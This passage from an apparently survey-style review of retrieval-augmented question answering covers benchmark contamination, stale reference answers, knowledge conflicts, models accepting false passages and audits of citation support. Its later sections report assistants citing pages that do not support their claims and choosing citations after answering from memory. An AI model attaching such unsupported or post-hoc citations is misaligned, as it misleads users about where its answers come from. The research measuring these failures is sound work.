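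Repeated questions raise the average score however the answers are graded, so these corrections do not overturn the overlap audit. But exact match may exaggerate the gap between repeated and new questions, because a system that has trained on a question has also seen how the annotators phrased its answer. The main results of Kamalloo and colleagues do not separate the two kinds of question, so the size of this effect is unclear.

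Seven of the systems were also tested on CuratedTrec questions from a 2002 contest, using the original collection of about a million news articles. CuratedTrec checks answers against search patterns that allow for some variation in wording. The best entry from 2002, a heavily engineered statistical system, beat the newer retrieval systems by about 20 points. None of the newer systems had trained on these questions or this collection, which suggests that their skill was partly specific to the datasets and Wikipedia passages they had trained on.

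Language models can now do the grading, but they also make mistakes. Among InstructGPT's wrong answers, the judges found 47 that contained claims they could not trace to a source. InstructGPT marked 30 of these answers correct, and GPT-4 marked nine correct.

Exact match also makes a poor training signal. *R1-Searcher* (2025) describes training language models to search by rewarding correct answers. Models rewarded for exact matches wrote shorter responses and scored lower on the tests than models rewarded for looser measures of overlap with the reference answer.

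### Outdated answers, leaked answers and newer tests

Reference answers also go out of date. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) picked out the questions whose answers change over time and looked up the current answers on the web. By July 2025, the reference answer was outdated for 24.19% of these questions in Natural Questions and 37.05% in TriviaQA. The percentages for the full datasets are lower, since most facts do not change. In a manual check, the lookup was 89.5% accurate.

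When reference answers are outdated, systems are marked wrong for giving current ones. Seven of the eight models that Jiang and colleagues tested were marked wrong for this reason on 10% to 16% of the time-sensitive Natural Questions items. The figure for the eighth, GPT-4o-mini, was 24.06%. That seems too high for a model released a year earlier, because it would mean that the model gave the new answer to almost every outdated question. GPT-4o-mini had also been used to extract the current answers from the search results, so it may have filled some gaps from memory and then given the same answers when tested.

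Large language models may also have been trained on the test questions themselves. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) explains that public benchmarks spread quickly to repositories and forums, so developers have trouble keeping them out of training text. This could have raised InstructGPT's scores on Natural Questions, but not ORQA's, because BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia before the dataset came out in 2019.

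Researchers still use the old tests despite these faults. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (November 2026) scores models by exact match on Natural Questions and TriviaQA to see whether changing a model makes it more or less accurate. Memorized questions distort such a comparison less than they distort an absolute score. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which describes a widely used index of current models, lists neither dataset among the index's tests.

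Haas, Yona and colleagues write in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) that recent models do so well on Natural Questions and TriviaQA that the tests no longer separate the best ones. OpenAI had released SimpleQA in 2024 as a harder replacement, with 4,326 questions about obscure facts. But it contained wrong answers and repetitive questions, including 119 on when Colombian municipalities were founded. Haas and colleagues cut it to 1,000 questions and added acceptable ranges for numerical answers. A language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Models may not search during the test, so it measures what they have stored and cannot replace Natural Questions as a test of retrieval.

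Memorisation now also affects tests of systems that search the web. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that one model, given four attempts per question and no search tools, answered 44.5% of the questions in BrowseComp, which are meant to require long web searches. When the same model could search a collection from which the researchers had removed all the supporting documents, its score fell to 8.0%. Searching without finding support led it away from answers it could otherwise have given.

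Each of LiveBrowseComp's 335 questions depends on an obscure fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was created. Every model scored below 2% without search. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed about the same effort for both tests. This suggests that the models used search on BrowseComp largely to confirm information they had already learned in training.

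Systems that search the open web can also find a benchmark's answer key. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this on medical exam questions in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. On one older dataset, their main test system found pages that gave away the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. Across six datasets, such leaks raised scores by up to 4%. ORQA, REALM and RAG searched fixed copies of Wikipedia, where an answer key is unlikely to appear, so their scores are largely free of this problem.

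## Whether replacing the document index updates the answers

The developers of REALM and RAG argued that their systems need only new text to learn a new fact, whereas a closed-book model needs more training. An operator replaces the old copy of Wikipedia with a newer one and encodes its passages, without changing the model's weights. Lewis and colleagues therefore call RAG's memory "human-writable". An update reaches the user only if the retriever finds the new passage and the reader answers from it instead of repeating what it learned in training.

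### The original demonstrations

Guu and colleagues give one example of success and one of failure. They pretrained REALM with a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, then replaced it with one from January 2020. In the successful example, the test sentence was "Jennifer __ formed the production company Excellent Cadaver." Wikipedia had no article on the company until 2019. With the new copy, REALM's top prediction was "Lawrence", with a probability of 0.13, and the next candidate had 0.01. With the old copy, it could not recover the name.

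The other test sentence had a gap where the name of the British prime minister belonged. REALM filled it with "Thatcher" whichever copy it searched. The answer was wrong for both copies, because Margaret Thatcher left office in 1990. Guu and colleagues suggest that the reader had memorized her name because Wikipedia mentions her so often. The Excellent Cadaver example was easier, because the reader had probably never learned who founded it and so had no stored answer to conflict with the new passage.

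Lewis and colleagues ran a larger test. They listed 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked RAG questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" using an index from each date. The last column of the table gives the remainder.

| Index | Named the 2016 leader | Named the 2018 leader | Named neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% | 26% |
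| December 2018 | 12% | 68% | 20% |

The index clearly controls most of these answers, since replacing it raised the share of 2018 leaders that RAG named correctly from 4% to 68%. But RAG was still wrong about 30% of the time with the right index, and more of those errors were unrelated names than outdated ones. The totals also don't show how many individual answers switched correctly from the old leader to the new one. It could be as few as 38% of the posts, the smallest possible overlap between the 70% RAG got right with the old index and the 68% it got right with the new one.

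All 82 questions had the same wording and concerned the same kind of fact, which Wikipedia usually states prominently. Wording can strongly affect whether a model answers from memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gave 31 open models a false statement about a country's capital and then asked for the capital. For one model, Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with an unfinished sentence that began "Of course, the capital of" changed the share of answers from memory by 95 percentage points. A test with one template could therefore make updating look easier or harder than it usually is.

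### Facts other than world leaders

*SituatedQA* (2021) directly tested whether RAG's result extends to more varied facts. It compared the answers DPR's question answering system, trained on Natural Questions, gave using Wikipedia from December 2018 and from February 2021. It separated questions whose answers had changed since 2018 from those whose answers had not. The table gives exact match in percent, with BART as a closed-book comparison.

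| System | Unchanged answers (267 questions) | Changed answers (209 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| DPR, 2018 Wikipedia | 27.3 | 7.2 |
| DPR, 2021 Wikipedia | 26.6 | 11.5 |
| DPR, 2021 Wikipedia, fine-tuned on newer data | 28.1 | 17.2 |
| BART | 28.8 | 5.3 |
| BART, fine-tuned on newer data | 28.1 | 6.7 |

Replacing the text produced only about nine more correct answers out of 209. Fine-tuning added about 12 more, and the researchers concluded that a new collection alone is not enough to keep a system current. The scores are low partly because the dataset is hard, since people matched the reference answers for only 57% of a sample of its time-dependent questions. But this difficulty cannot explain why, after the text was replaced, DPR did less than half as well on questions whose answers had changed as on those whose answers had not.

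Memorized answers cannot be the whole explanation either, because DPR's reader copies its answers from the passages. Any outdated answer it gives must therefore still appear in the new Wikipedia. Articles often keep old answers, such as the names of past champions in an article on a sports league. The system then has to identify which passage describes the present.

Retrievers are not good at finding articles from the right date without help. In *StreamingQA* (2022), DPR searched a collection of dated articles. For recent questions, the median gap between the dates of the articles it retrieved and the date of the right one was 1,101 days. Adding dates reduced the gap to 41 days and raised recall at 20 from 43% to 57%. An operator who adds new documents without removing the old ones may therefore need to give the retriever dates.

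### Replacing the answer inside a passage

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, left the retriever out and tested whether a reader follows a passage that contradicts its memory. Their main experiment had four steps:

1. Fine-tune a T5 reader on Natural Questions, with one DPR passage for each question.
2. Select questions that the reader answers correctly from the annotated passage, and whose answer is a person, place, organization, date or number.
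3. Replace the answer throughout the passage with another of the same type, drawn at random from the dataset.
4. Ask the question again, and record whether the reader gives the substitute, the original answer or something else.

One altered passage stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. When asked whom the country fought in the First World War, the reader still answered "Germany". Longpre and colleagues summarize such results with a memorization ratio:

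M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

where p_o is the share of questions for which the reader gives the original answer, and p_s is the share for which it gives the substitute. If a reader gives the original for 20% and the substitute for 50%, M is 20/70, or 29%. The ratio ignores the other 30%, although those answers are usually wrong too. When a passage gave the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" as "Chile" instead of "The Crazy Chicken", the reader answered "the oiled bird".

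The ratio was 29.5% for questions from the training set, 27.1% for development questions whose answers also appeared there, and only 1.5% for development questions with new answers. Readers therefore mostly repeat answers they learned during fine-tuning, so an update is most likely to fail when the system was trained on the old answer.

The ratio rose with the size of the reader, from under 15% for a T5 model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion, on questions with familiar answers. Fouilhé and colleagues also found that larger models relied more on memory, though the effect varied between model families. They note that some small models seem to follow the text only because they never learned the fact. This could also explain part of the T5 result, because Longpre and colleagues selected questions that the reader could answer with the passage, rather than questions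 it could answer from memory.

Readers also relied more on memory after Longpre and colleagues trained them on lower-ranked search results, which contained the answer less often. Training on annotated passages, which always contain the answer, nearly eliminated the problem, but such passages are expensive to collect.

As a remedy, they proposed adding altered passages to the training data, with the substitute as the correct answer. These extra examples amounted to a quarter of the original training set.

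| Questions | Memorization ratio before | After | Exact match before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 29.5 | 2.6 | 70.9 | 64.9 |
| Development, answer in training set | 27.1 | 1.9 | 62.7 | 64.2 |
| Development, new answer | 1.5 | 0.0 | 32.9 | 40.0 |
| NewsQA (questions about news articles) | 9.3 | 0.6 | 21.4 | 25.8 |

The exact-match columns show accuracy on unaltered passages. Accuracy fell on the training questions, where memorized answers had helped, and rose on all the others. The largest gain was on questions with new answers, so a reader that relies more on the passage also generalizes better.

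### When several passages disagree

Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, repeated the experiment with RAG and with Fusion-in-Decoder, which reads all its passages together. They replaced the answer in every retrieved passage.

| System | Passages | Answer among the retrieved passages | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | 5 | 62.5% | 15.3% |
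| Fusion-in-Decoder | 1 | 48.5% | 14.1% |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 5 | 72.9% | 4.8% |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 100 | 88.7% | 3.6% |

The ratio falls as the passages become more likely to contain the answer, consistent with the effect of retriever quality that Longpre and colleagues found. RAG's ratio is about three times that of Fusion-in-Decoder with the same number of passages. Chen and colleagues suggest that reading passages together discourages memorization, but better retrieval could explain some of the difference.

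RAG's reader can also give answers that are not in the retrieved passages. On the Natural Questions development set, 20.2% of RAG's answers did not appear in any retrieved passage, compared with 3.4% for Fusion-in-Decoder. Lewis and colleagues report that RAG was right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer. But RAG can also repeat an old answer after an operator has removed it from the indexed text.

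An operator who misses some copies of an old fact faces a bigger problem. When Chen and colleagues changed the answer in a random half of the passages that mentioned it, Fusion-in-Decoder gave the original for 52% of the Natural Questions items and the substitute for 25%. The passages supported both answers equally, so the preference for the original apparently came from the model's memory. That preference was weaker when the substitute was realistic, such as an answer from a different year, so random substitutes may exaggerate the effect.

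Altering the top-ranked quarter of the relevant passages changed about 30% of the answers, while altering a random quarter changed 8%. Corrections therefore work best in the passages the system ranks highest.

Retracting a fact is harder than replacing it. Chen and colleagues edited sentences to negate them, for example changing a passage that gave the year the Buffalo Bills won their division to say that they had not won it that year. Even when they negated every sentence containing the answer, Fusion-in-Decoder still gave the original answer to 71% of the questions. Its confidence often stayed the same or rose after the edits, so it did not reliably indicate that the passages contradicted the answer.

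### Accepting false passages

These experiments treat following the passage as correct, but passages can be wrong. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six language models on 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. Each model received either the correct passage or a version with a wrong answer inserted. The table shows the percentage for each of the two ways a model can choose the wrong source.

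| Model | Kept its own wrong answer despite a correct passage | Gave up its own correct answer for a false passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.2 | 31.3 |
| Claude Sonnet | 5.1 | 40.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.4 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3 | 4.1 | 52.9 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 60.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.7 | 62.6 |

The left column suggests that updating can work. On questions about news from March 2024, GPT-4o answered 8.8% correctly without a passage and 97.1% with the right one. The right column shows a drawback, as all six models accepted false passages far more often than they rejected correct ones.

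The models did not follow every false passage, and they were less likely to follow implausible ones. For example, the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation is 30 milligrams, but GPT-4o answered 20 without a passage. It answered 45 when given a passage with that figure, but went back to 20 when the passage gave 300. Models also followed a passage less often when they had been more confident in their answer without it. Neither implausibility nor a model's confidence is a reliable reason to reject an update, since a true change can be surprising and a model can be very confident in an outdated fact.

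Newer models defer to the supplied text even more readily in a simple test. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence before each of 450 questions, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. This was often reasonable, because the models knew only about half of the answers without the sentence. But the rates were just as high for the best-known third of the subjects.

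Claude and GPT-5.5 resisted the false sentence more often when the conversation already contained their own answer. Claude then followed it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%, and both rates fell to about 71% for the best-known subjects. Gemini barely changed. Most retrieval systems supply the passage before the model answers, and in that condition these models almost always followed the false sentence.

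Whether a model accepts an update may also depend on the kind of fact. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were harder to persuade about facts that change over time, and that whether a fact changes predicted resistance better than its popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found that popularity mattered and that the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry did not, but that study mostly covered stable facts, such as who directed a film. If the result for changing facts holds generally, models resist new information most on the facts that most need updating.

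### Why curing one error can worsen the other

A correct update and a false passage can look the same to a reader model, because both contradict the answer it learned in training. Training it to rely more on passages makes it miss fewer updates but accept more false claims, unless it has another way to tell them apart.

The remedy from Longpre and colleagues adds training examples in which the passage is false and the false answer is marked as correct. They note that memorization gives some protection against obvious misinformation. When a name replaced a date or number in the passage, for example, a reader without this extra training still gave its memorized answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. The remedy would probably weaken this protection.

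Wu and colleagues tried to correct the opposite error. Their method has the model answer with and without the passage, then keeps the answer it gave the higher probability, after adjusting for the generally higher probabilities of answers given with a passage. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. Errors from trusting a false passage fell from 30.4% to 10.7%, while errors from rejecting a correct one rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. The starting error figures are half those in the table above, apparently because they are shares of all cases, split equally between false and correct passages. On the table's scale, the share of false passages GPT-4o accepted fell from 61% to 21%, and the share of correct passages it rejected rose from 4% to 17%.

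Whether the correction helps depends on the index. Suppose 100 passages contradict the model's memory, and 90 of them are correct updates while 10 are false. Without the correction, GPT-4o would ignore about 4 updates and accept about 6 false claims. With it, GPT-4o would ignore about 15 updates and accept about 2 false claims, so total errors would rise from about 10 to about 17. At these rates, the correction reduces errors only if at least a quarter of the conflicting passages are false. It could suit a system that searches the open web, but it would worsen one with a carefully maintained index.

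Instructions also affect whether a model follows the document or its own memory. In Jeripity Venkata's experiments, the three commercial models followed the false sentence every time when told to use only the document, and 6% to 12% of the time when told to use their own knowledge. Instructions were less effective in *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025), which used longer passages and multiple-choice questions. When GPT-5.2 was told to answer only from the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower if the passage contradicted its memory with an implausible claim than if the two agreed. When it was told to answer only from memory, a plausible contradictory passage cut its accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7%.

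Sun and colleagues also added explanations of why the passage contradicted the model's belief. These helped when the task was to follow the passage but hurt when the task was to rely on memory. Instructions have a similar limit because they apply to every passage alike. An operator can instruct a model to trust an index that the operator has checked, but that instruction cannot identify a false passage in an otherwise up-to-date index.

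## Whether the retrieved passages support the answers

The REALM and RAG papers also argued that retrieval lets people see where an answer came from. Guu and colleagues considered this crucial for question answering because users need to know an answer's source before they can trust it. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that RAG's index is ordinary text that people can read, unlike a model's weights. Both systems can list the passages they retrieved, but the list alone does not show that those passages support the answer or that the model relied on them.

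### Correct, supported and used

Suppose someone asks when the Ellmere Bridge (an invented example) opened, and the right answer is 1932. The model's answer may be correct, the retrieved passage may support it, and the model may have used the passage, but some of these can be true without the others.

| Retrieved passage | What the model does | Correct answer | Passage supports it | Model used passage |
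|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The bridge opened in 1932" | Takes "1932" from the passage | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The bridge opened in 1932" | Answers "1932" from memory | Yes | Yes | No |
| "A flood closed the river road in 1932" | Answers "1932" from memory | Yes | No | No |
| "The bridge opened a year after the town hall" | Remembers the town hall's date and adds a year | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| "The bridge opened in 1923" (a misprint) | Takes "1923" from the passage | No | Yes | Yes |

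We can check whether an answer is correct by comparing it with a reference answer, and whether the passage supports it by reading the passage. Checking whether the model used the passage takes an experiment, such as removing or altering the passage and asking again. Longpre and colleagues ran tests of this kind, in which they replaced the answer inside a passage. Without such a test, if a model answers "1932" and the passage gives the same year, we can't tell whether the answer came from the passage or from the model's training.

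A user of ORQA or REALM can always trace the answer string to a retrieved passage, but that passage may not support the answer, as with the "seven" in the passage on food tax. RAG generates its answers, so the answer string may not appear in any retrieved passage.

RAG's developers could calculate each passage's share of an answer's probability, as they did for the Hemingway clue. These shares only compare the passages with one another, so they can mislead when BART can produce the answer without them. If BART gives "1932" a probability of 0.9 whichever passage it is given, a passage with a retrieval weight of 0.6 has a 60% share even though it didn't affect the probability. REALM's retrieval utility would be zero here because it compares each passage with an empty one, which RAG doesn't have.

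### RAG's own evidence

Lewis and colleagues tested RAG's search on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset whose annotators had marked evidence in Wikipedia. RAG's top passage came from an article with marked evidence in 71% of cases, and at least one of its top ten passages did in 90%. This is a good result for a system that had not trained on these annotations.

However, this test only compared article titles. RAG splits a 5,000-word article into 50 passages, and perhaps only one contains the evidence. Many FEVER claims name their subject, which makes the right article fairly easy to find. The figures also don't measure how often BART used the evidence. BART alone came within nine points of RAG's accuracy, so many claims did not require a search.

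RAG correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions examples for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. Lewis and colleagues present this as an advantage over models that only copy text from passages, but it is a disadvantage for a user who wants to check the answer. Some of these answers may come from clues in the passages, like the one about the town hall, and others from BART's weights, but the 11.8% figure does not separate them.

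Correct answers that appear in none of the retrieved passages are probably a small part of RAG's total. When Chen, Zhang and Choi tested RAG with five passages, the answer was missing from all five for 37.5% of the questions. At that rate, such answers would make up about 4% of all answers, or one in ten correct answers. The share would be lower with the 50 passages that Lewis and colleagues used for factual questions.

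### Long answers from random passages

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, tested whether a model uses the passages it retrieves when it writes a paragraph-length answer. They used ELI5, a dataset from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, such as how jellyfish function without brains. Their retriever started from REALM's pretrained encoder. ELI5 has no labelled passages for training, so they trained the retriever to pick out each question's own answer from a batch of 12,288 answers, then used it to search Wikipedia.

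Krishna and colleagues kept the retriever fixed while they trained the generator, so their experiment does not test joint training. The generator had 486 million parameters and read seven retrieved passages, followed by the question. The system ranked first on a public leaderboard. The researchers then reran it with random Wikipedia paragraphs in place of the retrieved ones.

| Measure | Retrieved passages | Random passages |
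|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L (overlap with human answers) | 24.42 | 24.20 |
| ROUGE-L when the search had found an annotated document | 23.74 | 23.91 |
| Share of the answer's words that occur in the retrieved passages | 52.3% | 51.2% |
| Share of its nouns and numbers that occur in the retrieved passages but not in the question | 34.4% | 31.7% |

The last two rows compare both sets of answers with the retrieved passages, although the generator never saw those passages in the random condition. Most of the overlap must therefore come from the shared subject and common words. The 2.7-point difference in nouns and numbers suggests that the passages had a small influence. Poor search cannot be the whole explanation, because the good passages in the second row made no difference to the score either.

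Volunteers also compared pairs of answers without knowing which was which. Across two settings of the generator, they preferred the answer based on retrieved passages 130 times and the one based on random passages 127 times, with 105 ties. Most of the volunteers were computer science students, who found the technical topics and long answers hard to judge, so they may have missed factual errors. But they could recognize large differences in quality, preferring human answers to the system's by 68% to 14% in one setting and 72% to 17% in the other.

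The generator may have learned what to write from similar training questions. Krishna and colleagues took 300 validation questions, found the seven most similar training questions for each, and had crowd workers compare them. For 81% of the validation questions, the training set contained at least one paraphrase. In Natural Questions, the same is true of about a third of the test questions. But the system scored 24.3 ROUGE-L on questions with a paraphrase and 24.8 on the 53 without one. Either the overlap between questions was not the main reason the generator didn't need the passages, or ROUGE-L is too crude to show the effect.

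Krishna and colleagues also suggest that the training data did little to teach the generator to use the passages. Only 28.8% of the nouns and numbers in the human answers appeared in the retrieved passages but not in the question, compared with 15.1% for random passages. A generator can learn to ignore passages that rarely help it predict the answer, as BART did when RAG's retrieval collapsed in story generation.

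ROUGE-L itself turned out to be a poor measure of these answers. The table gives scores on the validation set.

| Method | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG | 16.1 |
| Random answer from the training set | 16.2 |
| BART with DPR | 18.5 |
| The question, copied five times | 20.0 |
| Longest answer to the most similar training question | 20.7 |
| Longest human answer to the same question | 21.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |

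Repeating the question scores higher on ROUGE-L than two retrieval systems do, and the system's answers score higher than human answers that people strongly preferred. The nearly equal ROUGE-L scores for retrieved and random passages are therefore weak evidence by themselves that the generator hardly used what it retrieved. The volunteers' choices and the overlap between the answers and the passages are better evidence of this.

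The result probably does not extend to short factual answers, which the right passage often contains word for word. Fusion-in-Decoder, for example, answered almost no Natural Questions items correctly when given random passages.

### Measuring support sentence by sentence

Commercial search assistants now attach citations to individual sentences, so researchers can check support directly. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures:

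- Citation recall is the share of statements about the world that their citations fully support.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany.

They treated each sentence as one statement. Suppose an answer has three sentences. The first has three citations, two of which fully support it, and the other two sentences have no citations. Recall is then one third and precision is two thirds. A system that cited every page on the web after each sentence would have high recall but very low precision.

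Some sentences need several sources. If one page says that cycling improves heart health and another that it lowers cholesterol, neither fully supports a sentence that makes both claims. Liu and colleagues count both citations as correct, because the pages support the sentence together:

precision = (F + P) / N

N is the number of citations, and F is the number that fully support their statement. P is the number that partly support their statement, counted only when the statement's citations fully support it together but none does so alone.

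Researchers put 1,450 queries to four search assistants in early 2023 and had 34 trained annotators check the responses. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

| System | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
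| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

The annotators rated YouChat's responses the most useful, although its citations supported only about one sentence in nine. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between precision and usefulness, but it is based on only these four systems. They think copying explains the correlation. Bing Chat stayed closest to the wording of its sources, so its citations were accurate even when the text missed the point. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, for example, it copied statements about biological evolution.

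Recall was higher, at 63.4%, for Natural Questions queries with a short answer, the kind that ORQA, REALM and RAG were built for. It was only 44.3% for essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. A true sentence without a citation also lowers recall, so low recall does not mean that the unsupported sentences were false.

### Citations in current assistants

Later audits still find many unsupported claims. In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines and judged all of them bad at citing news. The largest recent audits concern Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that more than two billion people see above their search results.

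Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, submitted 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in March and April 2026. They split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages it cited. The pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the claims and did not address another 7.0%, so about 89% had support. However, if unsupported claims occurred at random, only about 31% of overviews with ten claims would have none. Citing more credible websites would probably not solve the problem, because Xu and colleagues found that a source's credibility had little to do with whether it supported the claim.

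Oumi, a company that makes tools for building AI models, found much less support when it tested AI Overviews for the *New York Times*. It used queries from SimpleQA, the set of questions about obscure facts. The overviews gave the right answer 91% of the time, but the cited text supported only 67% of their claims. 39% of the overviews were correct and had support for every claim.

The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that answers became more accurate but less well supported when Google replaced its Gemini 2 model with Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, while the share of correct answers that users could not verify through the linked sources rose from 37% to 56%.

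Google said the study had "serious holes" and objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble ordinary searches. Oumi checked only the text fragments that the citations pointed to, so it counted evidence elsewhere on the page as missing. Harder questions and stricter checking could explain much of the gap between Oumi's 67% and the 89% that Xu and colleagues found.

Such percentages also leave out claims that researchers cannot check against a cited source. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of medical questions, identified 24,060 statements in Google's AI Overviews but could score only 12,175 against a cited source. Some of the others had no citation, and the researchers could not open all the relevant pages for the rest. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview said to keep the child awake, but none of the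 cited pages gave that advice.

The medical audit used Oumi's automatic checker, which tends to miss support. Human coders disagreed with it on 19 statements, and for 16 of those they found support that the checker had missed. Oumi's own study used a newer version, so this error rate may not apply there.

### Research reports with working links

Assistants that write long research reports have done worse in some tests. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 130 research questions. For each citation in the reports, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the claim. The table shows the percentage of citations that passed each check for five of the models.

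| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

A reader who clicks a link will therefore nearly always reach a real page, usually on the right subject, and may take this as confirmation of the claim. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, including searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that the models confuse facts from different sources when there are too many to combine.

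The scoring rules may account for part of the low scores. They applied a citation at the end of several uncited sentences to all of them, even if it belonged only to the last one. A language model judged whether the citations supported the claims, with uncertain cases counted as failures, and the researchers reviewed only 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand.

Other measurements suggest that results depend heavily on the scoring method. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites results from DeepResearch Bench, one of the two sources of Onweller and colleagues' questions. By the benchmark's own scoring, citation accuracy was 78% for OpenAI Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. The models differed too, so the scoring cannot account for the whole gap, but a single percentage is of little use for judging an assistant without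 the rules used to calculate it.

### Citations chosen after the answer

None of these audits tests whether the model used the pages it cited. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. They use the term post-rationalization for when a model answers from memory and then looks for a matching document. This breaks the last condition even if the document supports the statement.

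They tested Command-R+, a model with 104 billion parameters designed for retrieval-augmented generation, on Natural Questions:

1. The model answered a question from five passages and added citations.
2. The researchers took a short phrase it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of another passage without any supporting facts.
3. They asked the question again and checked whether the model now cited the altered passage.

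When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if that passage was random, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. The model therefore seems to choose many citations by matching words.

This does not mean that 57% of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful. The model might have taken its answer from the original passage and then also cited the altered one because it contained the same phrase. Command-R+ drafts an answer without citations before it writes one with them, which makes such matching more likely. Other models may work differently. Wallat and colleagues describe a more direct test but did not run it. It would alter the relevant facts in the cited document and check whether the model changes its answer or relies on other evidence.

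## Whether retrieval reduces false statements

Lewis and colleagues reported that RAG wrote fewer false statements than BART, and others have since made similar claims about retrieval in general. For example, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes retrieval as a way to reduce hallucination by basing a model's output on retrieved text. Several experiments partly support the claim, but they define hallucination in different ways, and the benefit depends heavily on what the search returns.

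### Clues written with and without a search

Lewis and colleagues tested whether the Jeopardy clues RAG generated were factual, meaning that trusted outside sources could confirm them. Evaluators saw an answer and two clues, one from BART and one from RAG-Token, in random order. They could look up the facts online before choosing whether one clue was better, both were good or neither was. In one of the paper's examples, for the answer "Washington", BART incorrectly wrote that the state has the most counties in the US. RAG-Token wrote that it is the only state named for a US president.

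| Verdict on factuality | Share of pairs | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| RAG better | 42.7% | 193 |
| BART better | 7.1% | 32 |
| Both good | 11.7% | 53 |
| Both poor | 17.7% | 80 |
| No majority | 20.8% | 94 |

The paper's text gives a different figure for ties, with both clues factual in 17% of cases. The table is probably right, since its percentages add up to 100 and each corresponds to a whole number of the 452 pairs. The 17% seems to be the figure for "both poor", used by mistake. Evaluators also preferred RAG's clues for specificity, by 37.4% to 16.8%, but the percentages in that column add up to only 93, so at least one must be wrong.

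RAG clearly did better than BART, but the test does not measure how often either model wrote something false. If the preferred clue was always factual, RAG's clue was factual in 54.4% of the pairs and BART's in 18.8%, leaving aside the pairs on which evaluators reached no majority. The true figures could be lower, because an evaluator can prefer one clue even when both are inaccurate.

BART is a good baseline for isolating the effect of retrieval, because it is RAG's own generator and was trained on the same clues. But BART can store far fewer facts than the largest models of the time, so this comparison probably exaggerates how much retrieval would help a larger model. Lewis and colleagues also write that RAG hallucinated less than BART when answering MS MARCO questions, though they base this on reading examples and give no count.

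### Hallucination in conversation

*Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) reports how often models made false statements. The researchers trained BART, RAG and Fusion-in-Decoder to hold conversations using Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset of 22,311 conversations in which one of the two people could consult Wikipedia. They kept 58 topics out of the training data to test the models on unfamiliar subjects.

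Raters judged 100 responses on these new topics. They marked a response as a hallucination if some of it was factually incorrect or mixed up different ideas. They also recorded whether it contained some correct knowledge and whether it made them want to continue the conversation.

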